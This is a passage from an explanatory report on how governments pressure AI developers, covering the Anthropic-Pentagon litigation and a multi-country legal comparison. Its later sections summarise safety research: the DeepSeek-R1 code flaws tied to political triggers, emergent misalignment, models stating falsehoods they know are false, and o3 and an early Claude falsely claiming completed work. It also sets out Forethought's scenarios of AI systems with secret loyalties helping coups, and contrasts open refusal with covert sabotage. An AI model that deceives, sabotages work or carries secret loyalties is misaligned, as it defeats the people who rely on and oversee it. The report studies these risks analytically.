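In the other case, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one on 25 September. Section 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation.

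Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate" imply bad intent, but the majority disagreed. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. On this reading, the statute covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever the supplier's reasons. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's later petition quotes the majority as defining "manipulate" as to "arrange, operate, or control".

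Katsas also thought the department's fears were reasonable. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he cited restrictions that had stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested, and a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. He wrote that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the department could worry that a defence system would "fail to engage" when needed.

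The two courts disagreed about Anthropic's power over Claude. Lin called the usage policy a purely contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means, while Katsas thought Anthropic could enforce it through training. Both are right in part, because Anthropic can train refusals into a model before delivery but can't change it afterward. The example the government repeatedly cited in California was weak, because Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 only when the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

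Testing before deployment should catch many refusals of this kind, but it can't cover every situation in a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas said the model would still be unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Unpredictability is a good reason for the army to be careful with AI, but a less convincing reason to single out Anthropic, because every supplier's language model is unpredictable and every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

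Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

Her concern about the definition seems justified. If manipulating a product means arranging or controlling how it works, every manufacturer does it. A drone maker that stops its aircraft from flying near airports would fit the definition, as would a developer that trains a model to refuse questions about nerve gas. The remaining safeguards are the findings the secretary must make, including that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available.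 Courts usually defer to the government on such questions, particularly during a war.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its advocacy, and that prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough. This contradicts Lin's ruling less than it first appears to. The order before the D.C. Circuit covered only the department's own systems and its contractors' work for it, which a disagreement over contract terms could plausibly explain. Lin also had to consider a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies, which are much harder to explain that way.

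### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, either with the same three judges or with the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, had let the secretary bypass the law's procedures, and had overlooked evidence of retaliation. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports that Anthropic warned the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

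The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to accept because the ruling interprets a statute that covers "any person". Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive. The court had not announced a decision by then, so the designation remains in force.

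### Could the government compel a developer to work?

The department made "all lawful uses" a condition of a sale, and Anthropic was free to turn the sale down. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth also threatened to use, could create a legal duty to serve. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to perform them before other work. Trump used it in March 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators. Wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

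The government's best case under the Act could be for ordering the existing military version of Claude without the two prohibitions, since Anthropic already made that product and the prohibitions were terms in a contract. An order to retrain Claude so that it never refuses a military request would be more doubtful. The regulations under the Act let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could argue that Claude without its trained refusals is a different product, and that the order compels its speech. No court has decided whether the Act can be used to make a developer retrain a model.

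Joe Biden's administration used the Act more mildly in 2023, when it required developers of very large models to report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025. Hegseth's threat to use the Act went much further, and it was hard to reconcile with his other threat. As Lin observed, the government would have been treating Anthropic as essential to national security under the Act, while treating it as a danger under the designation.

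A fight over retraining might resemble the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple. The FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, arguing among other things that the government can't compel a company to write code. The FBI then got into the phone another way and dropped the case, so no appeals court ever ruled.

The government can also limit whom a developer serves. In June 2026 foreign nationals lost access to two of Anthropic's models. A suspension like this depends on users' nationality, regardless of what they ask, so it can affect a Canadian researcher in California as well as a company in Toronto. The United States usually restricts foreigners' access to technology through export controls, which can count giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. These controls apply most clearly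 to a file of model weights. Commerce Department guidance has generally treated remote use of software differently, as long as the user never receives the software itself.

### How this compares with China

Both governments have pressed developers to do things the developers would not have chosen. The table compares the two countries on who has to obey, what happens to a company that refuses, and whether it can resist.

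| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Every provider of a public AI service, and every organisation and citizen for intelligence work | Companies that sell to the government, and potentially others under the Defense Production Act |
| Penalty for refusing | Suspension of the service, fines, and detention or prosecution for obstructing intelligence work | Loss of contracts and exclusion from defence work, with fines or prison possible under the Defense Production Act |
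| Can courts reverse it? | No clear route to an independent judge | Yes, though they often defer on national security |
| Can a company decline and survive? | No public case of an AI developer refusing a firm security demand | Anthropic has |

The first row matters most for ordinary users. A Chinese developer must accept the content rules to offer a chatbot to the mainland public, whereas an American developer can ignore the neutrality principles and the Pentagon's contract terms and still serve everyone except the government and, for some work, its contractors.

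American courts have only partly blocked the government's measures against Anthropic. Lin blocked the broadest ones 17 days after the company sued, but in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the court weighed what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war. Contractors have therefore been unable to use Claude in Pentagon work, though they can use it elsewhere and other agencies can still buy it.

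Anthropic says the designation that followed its refusal cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), but no court has verified that figure. In the weeks after the government announced its measures, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about them. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, so some companies may now accept terms they would once have disputed.

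Anthropic nevertheless listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November at $83 each, and they closed that day at $97.17, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Michael said on television the next morning that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, as Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, and the shares fell back towards the offer price.

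Anthropic was in an unusually good position to refuse because most of its business did not depend on the Pentagon and the government still wanted its technology. In April, while the administration was defending the blacklist in court, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws, and the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use it. A small company that sells mainly to the armed forces would have found it much harder to refuse.

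## What do the European Union and other governments require?

The European Union's AI Act would have been little help to Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, even if the company had been European. The Act bans some kinds of surveillance, but it doesn't apply to AI systems that governments use only for military or national-security purposes. For civilian uses, it requires developers to respect people's rights, a requirement that some critics regard as a political programme of its own. Other governments promote official positions more openly. Russia has gone furthest, though so far it relies more on state support and procurement than on rules that bind every developer.

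### Rights in the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 for two main reasons, according to a commentary titled *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. It wanted to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that existing laws didn't sufficiently cover, especially risks to privacy and equal treatment. It also feared that member states would pass conflicting rules. The EU has no general power to legislate about values, so the Act rests mainly on the EU's power to keep the single market working. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, cites the treaty article that grants this power.

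Article 1 of the Act commits the EU to protecting the rights in its Charter, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". This doesn't prescribe what a chatbot says. Criticising the European Commission in every answer would not in itself break any rule in the Act, and praising it would not count towards compliance.

The Act protects rights mostly by restricting what people do with AI. Article 5 bans what the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* calls a very limited set of particularly harmful uses, including systems that manipulate people into serious harm, rate their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified treatment, or infer their emotions at work or school. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. A company that breaks these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or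 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. From 2 December, the 2026 amendment adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which are the closest Article 5 comes to a content rule.

The Act allows other sensitive uses under conditions. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that screens job applications. Both the developer and a bank that uses the tool have duties. The developer will have to check the data for bias, so the Act affects how such a system treats people. The Act has no similar requirement for a chatbot's political opinions.

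Most European limits on what a model may say come from national law. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France, and in November 2025 Paris prosecutors extended an inquiry into Musk's platform X to cover Grok's claims about the gas chambers at Auschwitz. Some national speech laws also protect politicians. *Freedom on the Net 2025* (Vesteinsson and Baker, 2025), the yearly survey by the American organisation Freedom House, reports that German authorities prosecuted people for memes about politicians under laws against insult and hate speech. If a developer trained its chatbot to refuse German users' requests for such jokes, the refusals would protect people in power, although the AI Act does not require them.

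### What the Act leaves to governments

Article 2(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, contains the national-security exclusion. The Act doesn't affect member states' powers over national security, whoever does the work for them. It also doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even by a private company. *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states and that defence policy is subject to international law.

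The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company in Toulouse sells the French army a system that finds vehicles in drone footage, the Act doesn't apply. But if the company then sells the system to the police for traffic control, the Act covers that use, and the company has to comply even though the army is also a customer.

National security is harder to separate from ordinary policing. When police use facial recognition to look for a bomber, the government may call it national security, while a judge may see a criminal investigation that the Act covers. According to the legal website Verfassungsblog, this difficulty, EU case law and other legislation may make the exclusion narrower than it looks. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law applies when a government orders telecommunications companies to hand over data, even for national security. The court could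 read the AI Act the same way.

The exclusion leaves each member state free to pass laws obliging developers to help an army, but doesn't itself impose that duty. France passed a law somewhat like this in 2023, widening the government's power to requisition goods and services when the nation is threatened.

### Is respecting rights a way of serving the state?

One can argue that the EU's requirements are similar to China's. The EU's treaty lists democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law among its values, and all four are also among China's core socialist values. In both places, officials chose the values, and foreign companies that want customers there have to take them into account. The technical methods are also the same. Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods, which developers use to make models follow human intentions and values, work equally well for any purpose. A government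 that can require developers to prevent "harmful content" can later broaden the definition, perhaps in the name of national security.

The objection to this is that individuals can enforce a right against the state. If an Italian city scored residents' behaviour and cut their benefits as a result, the ban on social scoring would apply to the city, and residents could go to court. Nobody in China can use the ban on harming the nation's image this way, because it protects the state from its critics. Ball and Hackemann draw a similar line, counting alignment as misuse when it violates internationally recognised human rights, to which virtually every state has formally committed itself, or when it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users.

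The second argument is better, because who can enforce the two lists, and against whom, matters more than the words they share. The Act promotes a political view of what people are owed, but it doesn't give officials a right to use a model or protect them from its criticism. The national-security exclusion weakens this defence, because intelligence services and armies can do some of the greatest damage to people's rights with AI, and people must rely on constitutions and human-rights treaties for protection against these bodies.

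### Russia's values test

President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's first AI law on 26 July 2026, after the lower house passed it in two days. Meduza's *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ в России* (2026) reports that the law kept a clause on "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" that had drawn objections during consultations with business. These values include life, dignity and human rights, as well as patriotism, service to the Fatherland, a strong family, collectivism and the priority of the spiritual over the material, according to CNews's *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект для поддержки духовно-нравственных ценностей* (2026).

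The law covers models with at least one billion parameters, which includes nearly every well-known chatbot. It makes respect for traditional values a general principle of regulation, but the concrete requirement applies only to models whose developers want one of two official labels. A "sovereign" model must be entirely Russian, while a "national" model may include foreign components under an open licence. Both labels require a Russian developer, Russian data centres and a finding that the model complies with Russian law and traditional values.

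The check is voluntary, and models that pass it can qualify for state support and public contracts, according to BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026). Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, add that the law doesn't prohibit other models, including foreign ones. A design studio in Moscow can therefore use a model that hasn't been checked, though personal data laws may limit what information the studio enters.

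Under a draft decree of 27 November, the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences would test a model by asking it questions and comparing its answers with reference data, partly with the help of other AI models, according to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). Developers would have to reveal the model's architecture and number of parameters, and let the institute send unlimited queries on any subject. The institute would update and publish the test questions at most once a year, so a developer could fine-tune its model on the old ones. Chinese providers can do this even more easily, since they write their own question banks.

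Vedomosti's *Минцифры разработало правила для развития ИИ* (2026) reports that a model with a good score would still need the security bodies' approval to get a label. The digital ministry would send them the application, and a government commission would then decide. Security officials could therefore block a model for reasons unrelated to its answers. Successful developers would get access to state data for training, apart from personal and secret information.

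The test itself looks cheap. Kommersant's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* gives the ministry's estimate of 498 million roubles for all developers over six years, or about 334,000 roubles for each of the 1,490 developers the ministry thinks the rules could affect. The computing requirement is likely to exclude far more developers than the cost of the test. Each cluster behind a national model must perform at least one exaflop, or a quintillion operations a second, and each cluster behind a sovereign model at least four.

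The voluntary test could become compulsory in some sectors. From March 2027 the government may name cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. The law's explanatory note mainly mentions state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the list could grow. Models already in use on 1 March 2027 could remain in use until September 2032 if their data is stored and processed in Russia. The law also makes violators liable, but the Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) notes that the authorities haven't yet set specific penalties.

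Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) goes further and describes the law as putting domestic models under state control. This overstates the current law, because developers can operate without a label, but it may prove accurate for the largest developers. According to Meduza, an industry source told the business outlet RBC that Sber's model would qualify as sovereign and Yandex's as national. The state already owns a majority of Sber, a bank, so officials don't need a values test to influence it.

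Putin has said that a model trained on "foreign values" quietly passes them on to its users. The experiments on state media partly support this worry, but also suggest that Russia may not need much of a test. Waight and colleagues found a link between an unfree press and pro-government answers. If it holds for Russian, a model trained on the Russian web would already lean towards the Kremlin. A national model could also bring in another state's positions. The definition doesn't stop a Russian company from building one on Alibaba's Qwen, and that model could inherit Qwen's refusals on Chinese politics.

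### Belarus, Vietnam, Iran and Kazakhstan

Ball and Hackemann, citing Freedom House, list Belarus, Vietnam and Iran among the countries where governments have reportedly intervened in AI models or tried to build ones that fit their political agenda. They don't say which each government did. The difference matters because developers are still free to build a different chatbot if the state only funds a patriotic one, but not if it bans certain answers.

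The evidence is weakest for **Belarus**, where no binding rule on the politics of AI models is publicly known. Its general speech laws are still harsh enough to make developers careful. A Belarusian who published a chatbot's criticism of the president would face the same courts that sentenced Andrei Parotnikau, a political analyst and blogger, to ten years in prison in 2024. Vesteinsson and Baker report that the charges against him included treason and promoting extremism.

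**Vietnam's** AI law, in force since March 2026, bans fake content that could seriously endanger national security or public order, and older laws ban propaganda against the one-party state. Just Security, an American website on law and policy, describes a boom in "sovereign AI", including a national data fund and a $400 million investment by the technology company FPT. FPT's investment reflects the profit it expects, and doesn't by itself show that the government dictates the output of FPT's models. But Just Security sees a risk that officials will use the promotion of local culture to justify censorship.

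In **Iran**, the government can control which models people can reach. *Freedom on the Net 2026* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports that it cut most of the population off from the internet for about 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked in February. Telecommunications companies later sold global access at five times the usual price to customers who accepted surveillance. A year earlier, officials had presented a prototype of a national AI platform that they said would keep working without the global internet. During a shutdown, such a platform could be the only chatbot most Iranians can use, so the government would not need content rules for foreign chatbots. Open-weight models that people had already downloaded would still run.

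**Kazakhstan** regulates AI more like the EU than like Russia. Its AI law, which took effect in January 2026, bans manipulative systems and social scoring and requires labels on AI-generated content. It does not test models for loyalty to official values. The government also backed KazLLM, a Kazakh-language model that Nazarbayev University built on Meta's Llama and released in 2024. Very little of the web is in Kazakh, so a government could want such a model for reasons unrelated to propaganda. Other laws in Kazakhstan still limit what people may publish, including AI-generated content.

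### Four contrasting cases

Governments elsewhere have mostly regulated narrower problems. Vesteinsson's survey of 38 countries found new rules on AI-enabled impersonation, harassment and harm to children, though officials misused some of these rules to restrict speech.

**India** came close to a political content rule in 2024. After Google's Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi is a fascist, a minister said the answer broke the law. The government then issued an advisory telling platforms to get permission before offering unreliable models to the public, but dropped that demand two weeks later. India now requires labels on synthetic media and pays for part of the computing power behind Indian models. Its older Information Technology Act creates a duty to serve the state, because officials can order anyone in charge of a computer system to help them intercept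 or decrypt data. Anyone who refuses can be imprisoned for up to seven years.

**South Korea** funds national models without prescribing their political content. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users when they are using generative AI, and it exempts AI for national defence and security. A separate state programme gives selected companies computing power to build "sovereign" models, a term that refers to who made the model. In January 2026 the government dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, from the programme, partly because its entry used a component from Qwen.

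The **United Kingdom** has no general AI law, but it places a strong duty on technology companies to serve the state. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, ministers can secretly order a company to maintain the ability to give the authorities access to users' data. A judicial commissioner must first approve the order. Apple reportedly received one in early 2025. It withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British customers and challenged the order before a special tribunal. The Online Safety Act makes platforms deal with illegal content, including some chatbot output, but it doesn't require loyalty to the government.

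The **United Arab Emirates** combines strict speech laws with state-owned developers. Its cybercrime law punishes people who damage the state's reputation online, and in 2025 the media regulator said that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures requires approval. An institute owned by the government of Abu Dhabi develops the Falcon models and publishes their weights, so people abroad can use them without being subject to the Emirates' speech laws.

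### The jurisdictions compared

| | Content rule | Duty to serve | Who is covered | Penalty | Independent court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Core socialist values and a list of bans | Intelligence, data and mobilisation laws | Public AI services; everyone for intelligence work | Fines, suspension, detention | No clear route |
| United States | Only for models that federal agencies buy | Contract terms; possibly the Defense Production Act | Federal suppliers; possibly other companies | Lost contracts, exclusion; fines or prison under the Act | Yes, with deference on security |
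| European Union | No general rule; some banned practices | None in the AI Act; member states decide | Developers and users of AI systems in the EU | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices | Yes |
| Russia | Values test for labelled models; general speech laws | Security service access to users' messages | Developers who want a label; online services | No specific AI penalties yet; prison for speech crimes | Weak |
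| Belarus | General speech laws | No AI-specific duty known | Anyone who publishes | Prison | Weak |
| Vietnam | Ban on dangerous fake content; general speech laws | User data for the police | AI developers and users; online services | Fines, prison | Weak |
| Iran | General speech laws | No AI-specific duty known | Anyone who publishes | Prison | Weak |
| Kazakhstan | Banned practices and labels; general speech laws | No AI-specific duty known | AI developers and users | Fines | Limited |
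| India | Labels on synthetic media; general speech laws | Help with interception and decryption | Platforms; anyone in charge of a computer system | Up to seven years in prison for refusing to help | Yes |
| South Korea | Labels and notices | None in the AI Basic Act | Companies that offer AI | Fines | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Illegal content on platforms | Secret orders for access | Platforms and communications companies | Fines, court orders | Yes, partly in secret |
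| United Arab Emirates | Speech laws; approval to depict national symbols | No AI-specific duty known | Anyone who publishes | Fines, prison | Weak |

The content rules, the groups covered and the penalties come from law, except that Russia's values test is still partly a draft and the American content rule consists of contract terms. Most of the duties to serve are also law, but the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses is a purchasing practice, and the reach of the Defense Production Act is untested. "No AI-specific duty known" means there is no public evidence of one, which is weak evidence that none exists where security services work in secret. The last column is based mainly on what happens in practice. Courts in Russia, Belarus, Vietnam, Iran, Kazakhstan and the Emirates can hear complaints against officials but rarely rule against the government on political or security matters.

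## Does training a model to serve a state make it less safe?

The claim that political training makes a model less safe can be technical or political. The technical claim is that a model that has learned to evade or misstate some facts may become less honest or reliable in other work. The political claim is that a model that always does what its government asks removes a limit on what governments can do. A model could have either problem without the other. For example, a chatbot could lie about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown but refuse to help a minister persecute anyone, and an army's model could be truthful but obey every order.

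### Code for a customer in Tibet

The most direct evidence for the technical claim comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The American cybersecurity company ran the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 itself, so the filters on DeepSeek's website couldn't affect the results. It gave the model 50 programming tasks. The system prompt described R1 as a helpful assistant that generates code and usually added whom the code was for, such as a bank or a company based in Taiwan, which was irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

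R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but its own figures give 43%, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after planning the whole program in its reasoning, whereas Western models almost always wrote it.

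CrowdStrike sells protection against security flaws and offers a free trial at the end of its page about the test, so it has an interest in alarming results. But it describes its method in enough detail for others to repeat the test. It used another AI model to judge the code, and that model was 91% accurate on 85 programs that a person had also scored. The model's mistakes would matter most if it judged code for Tibetan customers more harshly than other code, and CrowdStrike doesn't report checking for this.

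The sample for each version of the system prompt is also fairly small, at 250 programs (five attempts at 50 tasks). With that many programs, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for Tibet about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike could compare 120 versions with the baseline, so a few gaps of this size should appear even if the added words had no effect. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the whole pattern, since Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong are all sensitive subjects in China.

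CrowdStrike doesn't know why this happened, but it thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code. One of its examples supports this. A competent saboteur would want the program to work, but R1's code for a financial institution in Tibet wasn't valid PHP, the language it was supposed to use, so the customer would have noticed the fault as soon as they ran it. CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to follow the Party's values may have taught it to associate these names with bad things, and that the association then affected its code.

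DeepSeek also made a smaller model by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Cywiński found that this model states falsehoods about sensitive Chinese subjects much less often than R1 does, but CrowdStrike found that it often had even stronger biases in its code. If political training caused the insecure code, one would expect the less censored model to show a weaker effect. CrowdStrike also published no figure for R1's code when the customer was the Islamic State, which was on its list, so it is hard to tell whether the code gets worse for groups that Beijing dislikes or for any group the model has learned to disapprove of.

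The cause matters less to a buyer, because a hospital in Taipei that gets insecure code is equally exposed whether the flaw comes from political training or from something else in the data. CrowdStrike sensibly advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it.

### How narrow training can spread

CrowdStrike's explanation relies on an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. When the researchers asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, the fine-tuned model said that AI should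 enslave humanity. They found the same effect in one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The effect doesn't appear when the users in the training examples ask for insecure code, as a referee notes in the journal's *Peer Review File*. One plausible reason is that the model learns what kind of assistant would give such an answer, and an assistant that slips a flaw into a customer's program is probably malicious, while one that supplies a bad example on request is only being helpful.

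If this is right, how a developer meets a content rule could matter a good deal. Training a model to describe the tanks of 1989 as a parade teaches it to deceive the person who asked. That deception seems more likely to spread than a refusal such as "I can't discuss this", which shows the user the model's limit. The Chinese standard may encourage training in deception by limiting how often a model can refuse. This is only an inference from the results of Betley's team, which didn't test political answers.

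Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, come closer to state-mandated training because they trained on political opinions and false facts. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose. The model moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday preferences. Training on left-leaning answers instead moved it to the left. When they asked the right-leaning model open questions, such as what it thought of Black people, 28% of its answers contained extreme content, compared with none of the original model's.

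They also fine-tuned models on health advice and tested them on users with dangerous delusions. The table shows how strongly each model pushed back, on a scale from zero to one.

| What GPT-4.1 learned from | Pushback |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.74 |
| Supplement advertising with no false claims | 0.59 |
| Accurate food-safety advice in a pseudoscientific style | 0.58 |
| False food-safety advice | 0.10 |

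Fine-tuning on a hundred questions about food with false answers made the model agree with deluded people about other things. All the fine-tuned models scored within a percentage point of the original model on a school mathematics test, so a developer who checked only ordinary abilities would have missed the change. The political extremity tests included many leading questions, which biases part of the comparison in the theory's favor. But the shift in political views also appeared when the models chose between two written answers, with no AI judge.

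Graham and colleagues trained models on small sets of one-sided examples, whereas a Chinese company would normally mix political examples with many others and test the result for months. This should weaken the effect but may not remove it. The shift persisted when Graham's team added neutral data. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), part of a series from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that models became substantially more dishonest when misaligned examples made up 1% to 5% of otherwise clean training data, including on subjects the examples didn't cover. Those examples came from mathematics, programming and medicine, and according to the report, the results may not hold for large-scale training on human feedback.

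Developers may also be able to limit the damage. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples that would otherwise cause broad misalignment. When tested without the instruction, the model kept the narrow behaviour but showed much less misalignment elsewhere, perhaps because the instruction had already accounted for the bad answers. A developer in Beijing could try something similar by stating in each political example that the law requires the official account. It is not known whether this would work, but a test would need few resources.

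### What a censored model still knows

Unlike these experiments, Cywiński's study used models that their developers had already censored. His team wrote 90 questions on 12 subjects that Chinese models often misrepresent and collected more than 1,500 facts that a good answer could include. They asked each question ten times. A small Qwen3 model's answers included 26% of the facts. After the team fine-tuned it on examples of honest answers, its answers included 73%. None of the examples were about the censored subjects, so the model must have learned these facts before the fine-tuning.

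The models could also often recognise that their own false answers were false. When the team showed a model one of its answers as if another model had written it, the model judged whether the answer was true almost as accurately as an uncensored OpenAI model did. So at least some of the false answers were not honest mistakes.

The result applies directly to state-mandated training, but only on the subjects the state cares about. Cywiński's team didn't test whether censorship makes Qwen less honest about other things, such as whether it has finished a job. Models whose developers have no duty to uphold core socialist values have been dishonest about that too. The team mentions that OpenAI's o3 claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't done, and that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 invented a report of search results. The questions were also unusually hard for the models, because the team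 picked those that Qwen3 had answered least accurately.

The study is partly encouraging for inspectors, because a model that still distinguishes true from false is easier to check than one that has completely absorbed the official account. The best methods also worked on much larger models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba, though no method removed every falsehood.

A fairly simple experiment could show whether political training affects how a model behaves on other tasks. The team at Minzu University that trained Llama 3 to give official answers has the model from before and after that training. If somebody gave both versions CrowdStrike's programming tasks and a test of honesty on ordinary subjects, any difference would be much easier to attribute to the political training. Wider dishonesty is a plausible side effect in Chinese models, but nobody has demonstrated it yet.

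### Should a model be able to refuse its government?

Even if political training had no side effects, people could still object to a model that does whatever a government tells it. Defenders of such a model usually argue that accountable humans should make the decisions. Voters can remove a minister and courts can overrule one, but nobody elected the employees who write a company's rules for its model. If the model refuses an order from an elected government, those employees have in effect overruled that government.

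Obedience also makes a model more predictable. The judges who upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic worried that a model with trained refusals might fail when soldiers needed it. Obedience may make a model safer too, because people need to be able to correct an AI system or switch it off. A system that overrides them whenever it thinks they are wrong could lead to loss of control if its judgement is bad.

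The safety argument is much stronger against sabotage than against refusal, so one can want a model that sometimes refuses orders but never resists its operators. If a model openly refuses an order, its operators can retrain it, replace it or do the work themselves. They lose that choice when the model pretends to obey and secretly ruins the work.

The case against full obedience starts from the fact that rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, calls people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power. Its examples include soldiers, who have often refused to take part in coups, and the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy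 both resigned. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the refusals made the whole country aware that something was wrong, and Nixon resigned less than ten months later.

A government that replaced its soldiers and civil servants with obedient AI systems would no longer face this problem. Forethought describes a military AI system whose developers train it to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first. If the president then gives an illegal order, the system may carry it out. Forethought also describes how the head of an AI company could tell its AI systems to build successors with secret loyalties to him, and the army could eventually use those successors. A foreign government could try the same thing, but Forethought considers company executives the most likely to do so.

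These scenarios assume that AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, and that armies and governments have come to depend on it. The report, published in April 2025, judged that secret loyalties in the models of the time would be basic and easy to discover. Its argument assumes only that human refusal has sometimes mattered and that automation would remove it. Both assumptions seem right, and neither requires predicting a coup in a particular country.

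The report recommends that developers train models to follow the law and to refuse to help stage coups or build secret loyalties into other models. It doesn't propose that models refuse requests at their own discretion. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no one person control enough of it to seize power. Some of these rules would be in contracts, which the report considers a safeguard because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic has since shown that a government can still punish the supplier.

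### An order to audit the opposition

A hypothetical order makes these arguments easier to judge. Suppose a country's law lets the tax office audit anyone it likes and requires political parties to publish their donors' names. Six months before an election, a minister orders the tax office to audit all 40,000 opposition donors and to apply the tax code correctly to each. Every audit is lawful, but the order is plainly an attempt to frighten people.

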